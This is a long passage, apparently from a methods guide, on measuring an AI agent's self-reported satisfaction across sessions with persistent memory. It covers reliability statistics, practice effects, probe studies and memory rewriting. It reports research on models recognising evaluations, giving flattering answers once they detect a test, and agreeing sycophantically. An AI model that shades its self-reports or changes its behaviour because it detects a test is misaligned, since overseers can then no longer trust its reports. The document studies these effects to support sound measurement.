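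In PERSIST, letting a model reason before it answered generally increased the spread of its ratings. Tosato and colleagues ran this comparison at temperature 0.6 and added closed Claude models to it. The models wrote different justifications in different runs and reached different ratings, yet most of the GPT-OSS and Qwen 3 models assigned a higher probability to the rating they gave. A tester who reads the probabilities of the possible ratings directly from the model, instead of drawing many answers, can therefore miss this variation. After a page of reasoning, the model may put 0.95 on a 7, but that probability depends on that particular page. Another run might lead to a 5 with an equally high probability.

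### Whatever else is in the prompt

Two sessions seldom give the model the same text, even when the wording of the question is fixed. Hydari and Iqbal list things that can differ between apparently identical requests, including the memories the harness retrieves, the available tools, the current time, the contents of live databases, and whether a service timed out. For example, the team's bug tracker might show three open tickets one Monday and forty the next. Providers also change the models themselves, which a later section covers.

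If the harness puts the tickets in the prompt, the system reads the same forty tickets before every answer the tester collects on the second Monday. The tickets may lower all the answers a little, and asking more times won't reveal this. Averaging many answers reduces the effect of random draws, which differ from answer to answer, but not the effect of the tickets, which all the answers share.

Earlier conversation has a similar effect. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) measured the personal values that models expressed after conversations on different subjects, and all the models were less stable than people. When Mixtral played a set of fictional characters, the characters' ranking relative to one another became less stable as the conversations grew longer, but each character's own order of values remained stable. Measured stability can therefore depend on which comparison a researcher chooses.

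### Reliability with only one respondent

Psychologists call the consistency of a measurement its *reliability*. Lin applies the standard kinds to language models. *Test-retest reliability* is agreement between repeated runs of the same test. *Alternate-form reliability* is agreement between differently worded versions of a test, and *internal consistency* is agreement between questions within one test that should measure the same thing.

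The usual coefficients for these were made for groups of people. In its simplest form,

reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance)

A job-satisfaction questionnaire is reliable in this sense if the people who score high in March also score high in April. With a single agent, there is no variance between respondents, so the reliability coefficient is zero even if the agent's answers hardly vary.

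In an early study of models' stability over time, *Personality testing of Large Language Models*, Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2023) gave GPT-3 a set of questionnaires on 9 and 14 December 2022, and tested six other models twice, five days apart, in June 2024. They compared the two dates across the items of each scale, and agreement ranged from perfect to lower than chance would produce. For one scale, they could not calculate a coefficient because GPT-3's answers were constant on both dates and the method requires some variation. They also collected only one answer to each item on each date, so they could not distinguish a real difference between the dates from random variation in the answers.

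For one agent, measuring the spread in points on the scale is more useful. To check test-retest reliability, the tester restores the same memory state on several days, asks the same question many times each day, and compares the daily averages. To check alternate-forms reliability, the tester asks the question in different wordings on one day. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) made both comparisons, using three phrasings of the same items for the second, and found that the models' scores were unstable over repeated tests and sensitive to changes in the input.

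Cronbach's alpha, the standard measure of internal consistency, is high when respondents who score high on one item also score high on the others. If the tester treats 100 runs as 100 respondents and asks each item in a separate session, a run's answers to different items are independent, so alpha will be close to zero even if the agent's answers make perfect sense together. If the tester asks all the items in one conversation, alpha may be high merely because the earlier answers are in the model's context.

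A simpler check compares an item with its opposite. An agent that averages 7 out of 10 for "I enjoy this work" should average about 3 for "I don't enjoy this work". Lin cites a study in which models agreed that they were introverts and also that they were extroverts. An agent like that would give steady answers week after week, so its test-retest reliability would look excellent.

### Why one study finds stability and another doesn't

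PERSIST suggests that self-reports are too unsteady to be very useful. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Stable Personas*. They gave seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, either a description of an adult with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms or no description. Each description came in three wordings. The models wrote about a typical workday and filled in a 12-item ADHD questionnaire with a total score from 0 to 36. Three models that hadn't seen the description then rated the text using the observer version of the same questionnaire.

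Over 3,473 conversations, the self-reports averaged 1.2 with the low description, 18.5 with the moderate one and 29.0 with the high one. The choice of description accounted for 92.3 per cent of the variance, its wording for 0.5 per cent and the choice of model for 0.3 per cent. Variation between runs with the same set-up accounted for 6.8 per cent.

In a second experiment, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues ran the models through 1,370 conversations of 18 turns with a neutral partner and took the measurements after turns 6, 12 and 18. With the high description, the self-reports barely changed, from 28.2 early on to 28.4 at the end, while the observers' ratings fell from 17.5 to 14.0. With the moderate description, the self-reports began and ended at 16.8, while the observers' ratings fell from 13.2 to 10.8.

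The self-reports probably stayed stable because the models still had the description in their prompt, an advantage over the observers that Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues acknowledge. The observers' falling scores are harder to interpret, because the conversation may have moved to subjects where symptoms don't show, or the raters may have judged longer texts differently. Similarly, an agent with a SOUL.md file could describe itself the same way for ten weeks because the file hasn't changed, even if its behaviour has.

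The two studies found similar amounts of variation relative to their scales but drew different conclusions. With the high description, the standard deviation of the self-reports in Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues' study was 2.59 points on a 36-point range, or 7.2 per cent of the range. PERSIST's 0.3 points on a scale from 1 to 5 is 7.5 per cent. The comparison is rough because the first figure is for a total score and the second is for single questions, and totals normally vary less. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues needed to tell a score of 1 from a score of 29, for which an error of 2.6 points is small. The same amount of variation would be large for someone trying to detect a shift of half a point between two Mondays.

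Percentages of variance can also make sizeable differences look small. The descriptions spread the scores so widely that the leftover 6.8 per cent corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3 points. A tester who follows one agent with one self-description has no such spread between characters, so that leftover variation would make up about 90 per cent of the remaining variance. The wording of the description accounted for only 0.5 per cent, yet the moderate description produced an average score of 15.1 with numerical ratings and 21.1 with ordinary prose.

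Self-reports varied most in the runs without any description, which are the closest to an agent that has no file about itself. Their standard deviation was 4.45. Much of that came from differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 17.9 with a standard deviation of 0.9, and DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 7.9 with a standard deviation of 6.3. In the long conversations without a description, the average over all seven models rose by only 0.4 points, but Gemini 3 Pro's rose by 3.2 and Llama 3.3's fell by 2.5. These figures are rough because each model had only about 20 conversations, but they are enough to show that a steady average over several models can hide a change in one of them, which matters to a tester who has only one model.

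### How far apart two averages have to be

All of this can go into a single calculation. Treat each answer as the sum of the agent's long-run average, an effect of the occasion, an effect of the wording and the luck of the draw. If the tester collects N answers on one occasion and divides them equally among W wordings, the occasion's average has the variance

V = occasion variance + wording variance / W + drawing variance / N

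Take an agent whose answers are more spread out than in the running example, with a variance of 1.44 for drawing, 0.25 for wording and 0.16 for the occasion. (The corresponding standard deviations are 1.2, 0.5 and 0.4 points.) With 30 answers over five wordings,

V = 0.16 + 0.25/5 + 1.44/30 = 0.16 + 0.05 + 0.048 = 0.258

If the tester uses fresh wordings on the second occasion, the difference between the two averages has twice this variance, 0.516, and so a standard deviation of 0.72. When nothing has changed, about 95 per cent of differences will be within 1.96 standard deviations of zero, which is about 1.41 points in either direction.

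The 0.7-point difference between the two Mondays at the start is well within these limits, but the rise from 5.0 to 7.1 is outside them. The 1.3 points that remained after subtracting the effect of the weekly questionnaire are within the limits, so on this evidence they could be ordinary variation.

A tester who accounted only for the variance from random draws would set the limit at 1.96 × √(2 × 0.048), or 0.61 points, which is too low. Differences larger than that will turn up about 40 per cent of the time when nothing has changed. With 300 answers, the limit shrinks to 0.19 and the false alarm rate rises to about 77 per cent.

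With all three sources included, extra answers do little harm and little good:

| Mondays averaged at each end | Answers per Monday | Wordings per Monday | Variance of the average | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 5 | 0.258 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 300 | 5 | 0.215 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 0.216 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 30 | 5 | 0.086 | 0.81 |

Collecting ten times as many answers lowers the limit only from 1.41 to 1.28. The tester gets almost the same improvement by collecting 30 answers, each to a different wording. Using the same five wordings on both occasions also helps, because their effects then largely cancel, but the result applies only to those five. Even with unlimited answers and wordings, the limit would still be 1.11 because of the occasion variance of 0.16.

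The figure of 0.16 is invented, and a tester would have to estimate it for their own agent. One way is to restore the same notes on several days and measure the variance of the daily averages. If that variance is 0.258, and draws and wordings explain 0.098, the days themselves account for the other 0.16. Ten days would give only a rough estimate. A result in *Stable Personas* hints that the variance between days can be large. In its long conversations, lasting differences between conversations with the same set-up made up 5.5 per cent of the variance in self-reports, compared with 2.6 per cent for leftover fluctuation.

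Hydari and Iqbal suggest freezing the constructed prompt and replaying recorded tool results, which would reduce the occasion variance directly. For example, a tester could show the agent the same three tickets every Monday. The answers would be easier to compare, but they would only show how the agent answers when it sees those three tickets. The tester could instead average over several Mondays, as in the last row of the table. This works to the extent that the Mondays differ independently. If the tracker stays full for a month, three Mondays in that month give little more information than one. Collecting more answers on a single Monday cannot reduce the variation between occasions, because they all come from the same occasion.

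## Practice effects and other effects of asking

Averaging over more Mondays gives a steadier score, but each Monday adds another test to the agent's history. If the harness saves anything about that test, the saved information may change the agent's later answers. Such *practice effects* are easiest to see on tests with right answers.

### Practice with and without a right answer

In the Symbol Digit Modalities Test, patients use a key that pairs symbols with digits to call out the digit for each symbol in a series. Novakova, Rosenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Plateau of practice effects and noise with repeat SDMT testing*, studied the records of 71 people with multiple sclerosis who took this test about once a month, always with the same key. Their average score started at about 53 and rose by 0.54 points with each test until about the 18th, a gain of roughly nine points, then levelled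 off. The researchers calculated that a change of about eight points in one patient is enough to rule out ordinary noise with 90 per cent confidence, so practice alone could be mistaken for a real improvement.

The estimate that scores levelled off at the 18th test is for the whole group. When Novakova and colleagues left out patients with extreme scores, the estimate moved to the 24th test, and they had too little data to make one for each patient. The patients had also just started a new drug, which might have raised their scores. But Novakova and colleagues cite a similar study in which scores rose for two years, then fell back to their starting level when patients got a new key. Changing the key wouldn't have removed a benefit from the drug, so those patients had probably learned which digit went with which symbol.

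A question about satisfaction has no correct answer to learn, so practice can't improve the agent's score. It may make the ratings more consistent, if the agent says 7 because it said 7 last week. The agent may also reuse its wording. If it once explained a rating with "the release went well", it might find the phrase in its notes and repeat it in a week without a release. Or the agent might infer the test's purpose. If its notes mention that the team tracks satisfaction to decide whether the agent is working well, it may give the rating that a well-functioning agent would give. Repeating an earlier rating can hide a real change in the agent, and fitting the rating to the test's presumed purpose can raise it from 5.0 to 7.1 when nothing about the work has changed.

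Consistent answers don't prove that an agent remembers its earlier ones. *PICon* (2026) tested persona agents (chatbots that play a described person) by asking them the same questions again in a new session with all earlier context removed. Average consistency ranged from 0.31 for one group of agents to 0.92 for another. A tester therefore has to compare an agent's answers with and without the notes about earlier tests to find out whether memory makes them consistent.

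### Which effects need memory

Asking can affect an answer through four mechanisms, and persistent memory plays a different part in each:

| Mechanism | Without persistent memory | With persistent memory |
|---|---|---|
| The agent remembers the questions | Only questions that the model saw in training | Also questions from earlier Mondays |
| An earlier answer affects the next one (self-commitment) | Only within one conversation | Also from one Monday to the next |
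| The question shifts the model's internal state | Every time | Every time |
| The agent recognises that it is taking a test | From the question and its setting | Also as the same test it took before |

An effect that is equally strong in week 1 and week 10 cancels out when the two weeks are compared. The effects in the right-hand column are a bigger problem because they can grow as the notes accumulate. Memory can also strengthen an effect that would occur without it. For instance, the agent might recognise the satisfaction question as a test half the time in week 1 but every time in week 10, because its notes mention a weekly survey.

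Remembering the questions is the simplest of the four to check. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, tested for memorised questionnaires by asking a model for the text of a numbered item, and by showing it one item and asking for the next. The model replied that it couldn't recall the text and didn't invent any, although the audit could not rule out that paraphrases were in the training data.

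For an agent, the tester can give the same two requests to two forks in week 10, one with its notes and one with an empty memory. If only the fork with notes can supply the next question, the question came from persistent memory. If neither can, the notes may still contain something that affects the answers, such as a note that the team cares about morale.

### Self-commitment

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured how a model's answer to one question affects its answer to a different one. The experiment used 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nineteen had been through instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and the other three were base models, which had not. There were six yes-or-no questions about each of 120 things, including chess, tomatoes, penguins and politicians. The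 questions about chess, for example, included whether it is a sport, whether it is a game and whether it is physically demanding. Pairing each question with every other question about the same thing, in both orders, gives 30 pairs for each thing and 3,600 in total.

In the main version, the prompt told the model to answer as a randomly selected adult in a short opinion survey. Armstrong then put in the first question with a forced answer, Yes or No, as though the model had given it, and asked the second question. The two versions of each conversation differed in exactly one token, so any difference in the second answer had to come from that token. Armstrong measured it like this:

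ℓ(q2 | a1) = log P(Yes) − log P(No)

κ(q1, q2) = ℓ(q2 | a1 = Yes) − ℓ(q2 | a1 = No)

Here ℓ is the log-odds of a Yes to the second question q2 after the first answer a1, and κ is the *coupling* between the two questions. Suppose the model says Yes to the second question with probability 0.8 after a first Yes and 0.5 after a first No. The log-odds are then about 1.4 and 0, so the coupling is about 1.4. It would also be about 1.4 if the probabilities were 0.995 and 0.98, so a large coupling doesn't always mean a visible change in the answers.

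The first answer changed the probability of a second Yes by 0.06 to 0.22 on average in 21 of the models, and by 0.71 in the other, the smallest Qwen 3 model. In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, a Yes to the first question made a Yes to the second less likely for most question pairs. Some of this may be reasonable, since a model that has called a tomato a fruit has a reason not to call it a vegetable. Survey researchers are familiar with this effect and with the opposite one, in which a first Yes makes a second more likely. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) labels many of its 18 question pairs "contrast" or "consistency" accordingly.

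Armstrong also looked for the effect inside the models. As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers for each token and updates it at every layer. Armstrong subtracted the list for the forced No from the list for the forced Yes, then averaged the differences over many questions to get one shared direction in each model's internal space. To remove this direction, Armstrong set each list's value along it to the average for ordinary text, across a band of layers. At most 17 per cent of the coupling remained in any model, compared with at least 75 per cent when Armstrong removed a random direction from the instruction-tuned models. Most of the effect therefore depends on the same direction whether the questions are about foods or politicians.

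How a model uses this direction depends on the rest of the prompt. One Qwen 3 model with 4 billion parameters had a positive coupling for 12 per cent of pairs when the prompt described a survey respondent, and for 81 per cent when it described a helpful assistant. An agent's notes also come before the question and can change what sort of character the model plays, so the same remembered answer might raise the rating in week 3 and lower it in week 10.

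Removing the direction is not much use in a weekly test. It requires access to the model's internals, which companies don't normally provide for models they host. It also changes answers that have nothing to do with earlier ones. Even with a refinement that left general language ability almost intact, only 60 and 66 per cent of two Qwen 3 models' Yes or No answers to single questions stayed the same.

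Applying Armstrong's results to remembered self-reports is an inference. The models in the experiment never answered the same question twice or rated themselves on a scale, and they always had the first answer in the same conversation. In the weekly test, the earlier answer would be a line in the model's notes, perhaps "I said 7 last Monday". The experiment makes it plausible that such a line affects the next rating, but it doesn't show by how much or in which direction.

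*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) is more relevant because its models answered the same question twice. They became more confident in their first answer when they could see it, and were reluctant to change it even after opposing advice. Those questions had correct answers, though, and a model might respond differently to questions about its own mood.

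The tester can use forks to measure directly how much a remembered rating affects the new one. Suppose the notes record a rating of 7 from last Monday, and the tester changes it to 3 in half of the forks. If the forks with the 7 give an average rating of 7.1 and the forks with the 3 give an average of 6.1, each point in the remembered rating moves the new rating by a quarter of a point. Kocielnik and colleagues used similar logic when they compared shared conversations with separate ones.

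### What a question does to the model's internal state

Asking a model about something can also affect that thing, even when the model has no record of an earlier test. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tracked this effect in eight instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played the user.

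Martorell and Bianchi built *probes* for four states: wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. To make the wellbeing probe, they had a model answer neutral questions once under an instruction to be happy and once under an instruction to be sad. The difference between the model's average internal activity under the two instructions gives a direction, and the probe score is how far the activity lies along that direction at a given moment. To check the probes, they shifted the models' activity along each direction while the models wrote replies. A separate model judged which replies expressed more of the state, and it was right more often than chance for every model and state.

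After every turn, the researchers asked the model to rate its state from 0 to 9, with questions such as "could you rate how happy you are right now". The rating was the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. They removed the question and the answer before the conversation continued.

Between the first and last turns, the average ratings rose for all four states, by 0.30 to 0.86 points. Meanwhile, the probe scores for wellbeing, interest and focus fell by 0.33 to 0.63 standard deviations, and only the score for impulsivity rose. Someone who saw only the ratings would have concluded that the models were getting happier, even though the probe score for wellbeing fell.

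Martorell and Bianchi found that the ratings matched the probe scores better when they took the scores after asking the rating question. Among the combinations of model and state with a clear positive relationship, probe scores from the model's last ordinary reply explained 2.0 per cent of the variation in ratings, while scores from the start of its answer to the rating question explained 13.6 per cent.

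They then compared the start of that answer with the start of the model's reply to the user's actual next message. The question displaced the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and so did a neutral question about the length of the previous reply. Mentioning feelings therefore doesn't explain why the displacement is large. Both questions changed the subject abruptly and asked for a single number. Either feature might be responsible, but the experiment didn't separate the two.

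Subtracting week 1 scores from week 10 scores doesn't cancel out the displacement, because the displacement wasn't constant. A constant displacement would have left the correlations between scores unchanged, but they fell. The median correlation was 0.50 between scores at the start of two consecutive ordinary replies, and only 0.12 between scores at the start of the rating and at the start of the reply to the user's next message. Probe scores after the question therefore held little information about what they would have been without it, and subtraction can't restore that information.

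The experiment doesn't show what happens when someone asks repeatedly, because Martorell and Bianchi deleted each question and answer, so the model never had an earlier rating in its context. The rise over ten turns therefore can't be a practice effect and came from something in the growing conversation. The study also doesn't show that the displacement builds up, since deleting the question removed it completely. In a weekly test, the question would displace the state again each week, whether or not the model had notes about previous weeks.

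The rising ratings are still a warning for anyone testing an agent with a growing notes file, because ratings can drift upwards as the context changes, even without any memory of earlier ratings and while a more direct measure falls. A notes file differs from a ten-turn conversation, so an agent's ratings might drift differently or not at all.

However, the ratings weren't meaningless, because pushing a model's activity along a probe's direction moved the rating the expected way in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state. But the rating was more closely related to the probe for its own state than to any of the other three in only 9 combinations, so a satisfaction rating might partly reflect something other than satisfaction. Larger models did no better at this, but the largest had only 27 billion parameters. Martorell and Bianchi used one wording for each state and compressed versions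 of the models. They acknowledge that the probes may measure the emotion a model expresses in its text rather than a separate inner state, and they take no position on whether the models experience anything.

### Recognising the test

People tend to present themselves favourably on personality questionnaires, and so do language models when they can tell that they are answering one. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models a 100-item personality questionnaire in batches of 1 to 20 items, with a new session for each batch. When GPT-4 saw 20 items at once instead of one, it described itself as more outgoing, conscientious, open and agreeable, and less neurotic. The average shift was 0.82 points on a five-point scale, or 1.20 human standard deviations.

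GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognised a personality survey from five randomly chosen items more than 90 per cent of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality survey had about the same effect on its answers as showing it five items, even when it saw only one question. The experiments show how recognising a test can change a model's score without any change in the trait the test measures, though they are old and current models may respond differently.

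These results also suggest how persistent memory might affect an agent's answers. Suppose the tester asks only one question each Monday to avoid giving the purpose away, but the harness saves every question. In week 10, the agent reads the tenth question with the previous nine in its notes, much as GPT-4 saw several items in one prompt. If it then gives more flattering answers, its satisfaction will appear to rise week by week.

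Recent models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of AI systems at work and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from ordinary use. The full set had 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest in each family scored highest.

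Li and colleagues treat these results as an upper limit on what a model would notice by itself, because the model knew from the question what to look for. They cite other work on what models notice unprompted. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in one set of tests. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being evaluated in 20 per cent of cases early in training and 80 per cent later. A model that doesn't mention the test may still have recognised it. Li and colleagues also cite experiments in which researchers changed how models behaved on safety tests by altering the internal signs of this awareness.

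A model may recognise a questionnaire even if it doesn't look like one. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) had small models explain how they told tests from real use, and sorted their explanations into cues such as the format of the task, memorised material and reasoning about the situation. It found that the models relied less on format and more on context as they got larger. Replacing the 0 to 10 scale with a conversational question may therefore hide the test from a small model but not from a large one, which could notice that a colleague asks about satisfaction at nine every Monday.

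The models tested by Salecha and colleagues and by Li and colleagues had no notes about earlier tests. An agent with such notes may have information about who reads the results and how it answered last time. This information could influence its answers, in addition to the effect of recognising that it is being tested.

### What reduces these effects, and at what cost

Alternate forms, like the new key for the symbol test, are the usual remedy in human testing. They help when people have learned the material itself. An agent with the line "I told them I was a 7" in its notes can reuse the 7 however the tester phrases the question. Rewording doesn't hide a test's purpose very well either. When Salecha and colleagues paraphrased their items, the shift towards flattering answers stayed about the same. The shift roughly halved when they negated every item, so that agreeing with a statement meant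 less of the trait. A tester can mix items such as "I don't enjoy this work" with their opposites, but positive and negative items don't always measure the same thing.

New wording also adds noise. For an agent with a wording variance of 0.25, using a single fresh wording on each of two Mondays adds 0.5 to the variance of the difference between the two results, which alone gives a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. To reduce this noise, the tester can calibrate the forms by giving each one to many forks of the week 1 agent. If form A averages 5.0 and form B 5.4, the tester subtracts 0.4 from later results on form B. This requires a second round of testing, and the 0.4 may no longer be right once the notes have changed. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) also gave its alternate forms to people, a sensible precaution because people don't answer two versions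 of a question identically either.

A tester could also make the flattering answer less obvious. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) studied a format in which models chose between statements matched for how good they sound. It also compared instructions to answer honestly with instructions to make a really good impression. In the matched format, the bug-fixing agent might have to choose between "The work is interesting" and "The team is helpful". The tester would learn which statement fits better but not how well either fits, so the agent's choice could stay the same even if it became more satisfied with both the work and the team.

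Rotating the items means asking different questions from a larger pool each week. If three of twelve questions are asked each Monday, each returns every fourth week, so the agent has less exact repetition to remember. But scores from neighbouring weeks then come from different questions, and single items are unreliable. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) found that when 50 models answered three identical items twice, the two answers matched exactly in only 70.5 per cent of cases. When it averaged each model's answers to 35 repeated items, the averages from the two presentations correlated at 0.915 across models. This is a good reason to rotate large sets instead of single questions. But the correlation reflects differences between models, so a set that separates 50 models well might still miss a small change in one of them.

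With a double baseline, the tester gives the test twice at the start and measures change from the second result. Tappen, Newman and colleagues (2023), in *Study protocol for “In-vehicle sensors to detect changes in cognition of older drivers”*, planned this for many of their quarterly tests of drivers aged 65 and over, because the largest practice effect usually comes between the first and second attempts. The method requires one extra test and delays the start of the study. It works badly if the practice effect keeps growing after the second test. In the multiple sclerosis study, a second baseline would have removed only about half a point of the nine-point gain.

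For an agent, it may remove even less. The notes from the second test can still affect the third, and the effect need not level off, since every test may add another line. Before starting week 1, the tester could repeat the test until the scores stop rising, but this would fill the memory with material about satisfaction, and the results would describe an agent that had already spent weeks answering questionnaires.

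Placing questions in ordinary work makes the test harder to recognise. After a release, for example, a team member might ask the agent how it found the job and whether it would like to do the next one. But the answers will vary more between occasions, because they will also reflect what happened that day. The tester also gets fewer answers and has to score free text. The harness may be more likely to save the exchange, because it looks like feedback about work. The question would probably still shift the model's internal state, since the neutral question in *Don't Ask* did so as much as the emotional one. Watching which tasks the agent picks avoids the question, but those choices can reflect many things besides satisfaction.

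The most direct remedy is to keep the test out of the agent's memory. Each Monday the tester makes forks from the agent's current state, asks them the questions and deletes them, so the original never takes the test. The agent therefore can't remember the questions or its answers from earlier Mondays, or recognise a weekly routine. It may still recognise a test by its content. Earlier answers can also affect later ones within a questionnaire unless the tester uses a separate fork for each question, which requires many more runs.

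The method works only if the tester can copy the original agent's whole state and no information about the test gets back to the original. A fork that can write to the team's bug tracker or a shared database may leave traces that the original later reads, and a colleague might mention the survey in a chat with the original. Cutting the fork off from those services prevents the first kind of leak but also changes its prompt, so it may not answer as the original would have. On commercial assistants, the tester has to rely on whatever the provider offers, such as ChatGPT's temporary chats. If the team plans to keep asking the original how it is doing, answers from forks that had not been asked the question before won't predict what it will say.

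## How one session carries over into the next

If the tester questions the original agent instead of a fork, the exchange can end up in its memory. Suppose that in week 2 the agent replies, "6, maybe 7. The release went well, but the tests kept failing, so it's hard to judge." The answer might then go through these versions:

1. In the daily notes that evening: "Satisfaction 7/10 because the release went well."
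2. In SOUL.md, after a rewrite in week 4: "I enjoy my work, especially releases."
3. In week 10, the same line from SOUL.md, which the harness loads into the prompt ahead of the tester's question.

The doubt is gone by the first evening, and by week 4 a remark about one week has become a claim about a general trait. These are examples of *carry-over*, which is any influence an earlier session has on a later one through persistent memory. To find where an answer changed, the tester needs a record of each step.

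### From an answer to a note

First, the agent or the harness selects what to save. It may save a surprising answer of 8 but skip a routine 5, so the notes can be unrepresentative of past answers even if every line is accurate. To detect this, the tester needs the full transcripts and any candidate notes that the harness rejected, as well as the saved notes.

Next, a model shortens the material. (Some harnesses also summarise long sessions while they are running, which a later section covers.) *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) points out that developers tune memory systems to produce short text that is easy to retrieve, which favours dropping hedges, attributions and dates. It cites a 2026 study by Kwon that measured how often stored claims lost their original standing, for example when a rumour became a plain fact. This happened in 55 per cent of memory entries drawn from conversational hearsay,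 but only 7 per cent of those from business email. A casual reply about satisfaction is probably more like the conversations, so a rating of "maybe 7" could easily be stored as "7".

In *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), telling the model that writes the memory to keep hedges and attributions reduced the rate at which an agent wrongly granted requests based on hearsay from 0.45 to 0.10. The doubt had to be part of the claim itself, because a separate label marking the claim as uncertain didn't work. One of the models granted the requests no matter how tentative the stored text was. For the weekly test, the tester should log the instructions for writing memory along with the notes, because a change in those instructions could change later self-reports.

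Shortening can also add claims. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, checked 400 memory entries against the conversations behind them. They split each entry into claims and counted it as supported only if the history supported all of them. The note in the example makes three claims: that the agent rated its satisfaction 7, that the release went well, and that the release was the reason for the rating. The agent stated only the second clearly. In Liu and Zhao's two collections, 17 to 21 per cent of entries were unsupported. Typical errors were an invented cause, a wrong date, or a plan recorded as a past event. The figures are approximate because language models did the labelling and the search through each history was limited.

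Having another model check every entry before the harness saves it doesn't reliably keep out unsupported entries. The three models that Liu and Zhao tried let through 59 to 89 per cent of them. Checking entries only against the passages their writer cited is also unreliable, because nearly 60 per cent of the many entries that looked unsupported on that basis had support elsewhere in the history. A tester should therefore keep whole transcripts, not just the passages an entry cites.

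### Repeated rewriting

Merging notes into a self-description means rewriting text that a model has already rewritten. The best evidence on the effects of this comes from notes about solving problems. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 19 abstract puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without any memory and had it turn the correct solutions into general lessons. It still solved all 19 when it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, but only 10 by the tenth round when it updated the lessons after each puzzle. Both sets of lessons came from the same correct solutions, so the rewriting caused the damage.

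In a further test, Zhang and colleagues let coding agents manage their own memory over 400 steps. With GPT-5.5, accuracy rose from 78 per cent without memory to a peak of 80 per cent, then fell to 68. With Claude Sonnet 5, it rose from 40 to 58, then fell to 48. Rewriting its memory therefore doesn't always leave an agent worse off than having none, but accuracy fell from its peak even with these recent models.

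One cause was that lessons lost the conditions under which they applied. A self-description such as "I enjoy releases when the tests pass" could similarly become "I enjoy releases". The result also depended on how the agent grouped its updates, even with the same experiences. Two copies of the bug-fixing agent could therefore do identical work but end up with different self-descriptions because one summarised its notes nightly and the other weekly.

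*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that errors will grow faster than the number of summaries if the system throws away the originals, because a mistake in one summary also affects what the system looks up when it writes the next. Even without that extra effect, small losses add up, because no later rewrite can restore words that are missing from the only copy. If each weekly rewrite has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the words "when the tests pass", the chance that they survive ten rewrites is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent.

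Some systems degrade much less. *Remember Before You're Asked* (2026) tested its own memory system over 20 rounds of consolidation on nine long dialogues. The share of newly written entries with invented content was high from the start but didn't grow, going from 0.266 to 0.247. Retention of rare facts fell by about 12 to 13 per cent, or less than 1 per cent per round. These results come from the system's developers, who designed it to make forgetting reversible. For a self-report, the loss of rare facts may matter most, since one bad week is the kind of detail that could disappear.

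Rewriting can also change the explanation of an old event. *Use and Disuse* (2026) follows an agent in a simulated household that failed to find an apple and a potato before it ran out of moves. After later searches turned up the same kinds of object, the explanation in its memory became that searching had taken too many moves. That may well be the better explanation. But if the bug-fixing agent's notes are later rewritten to attribute a low rating in week 2 to bad luck, a tester who reads only the latest notes won't know what the agent said at the time. The tester should save every version of the self-description, along with the notes that went into each rewrite.

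### When the agent reads its own notes

By week 10 the memory may contain several accounts of how satisfied the agent is, and the model may rely on an old one. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, tested for this kind of error with facts that change over time. In one test, every relevant fact was in the prompt, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash still got 36 of 306 questions wrong. Judge models from two families agreed that in 16 of the 36 cases it had used an outdated or incomplete version of the facts. The 16 is an upper estimate, since human labellers put fewer failures in this category. The paper's own benchmark targets such errors, including cases in which an earlier value is more prominent or appears more often than the current one. Five notes about a miserable week 2 could similarly outweigh one about a better week 9.

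A stored conclusion can also prevent the agent from finding evidence against it. *Belief Memory* (2026) gives the example of an agent that records that an online service failed, and is then less likely to try it again and discover that it works. Similarly, an agent whose notes include "I dislike old bugs" may choose fewer of them and never have an experience that contradicts the note. Notes about other people's opinions can also influence what an agent says. When Pulipaka and colleagues stored users' beliefs in memory, the median model agreed inappropriately in 97 per cent of cases, although they had searched for cases likely to cause this. A note that the team hopes the agent is happy could therefore raise its rating.

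Over many sessions, the agent's own answers make up a growing share of what it reads. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this loop with factual questions. At each of 150 steps, a model answered from a sample of stored records, and the software added the answer to the store. The software never removed a record. In 220 runs that began with 90 per cent false records, most stores ended either mostly false or mostly true. Only 3.6 per cent of the runs ended between these two groups, compared with the 20.6 per cent expected from an even spread.

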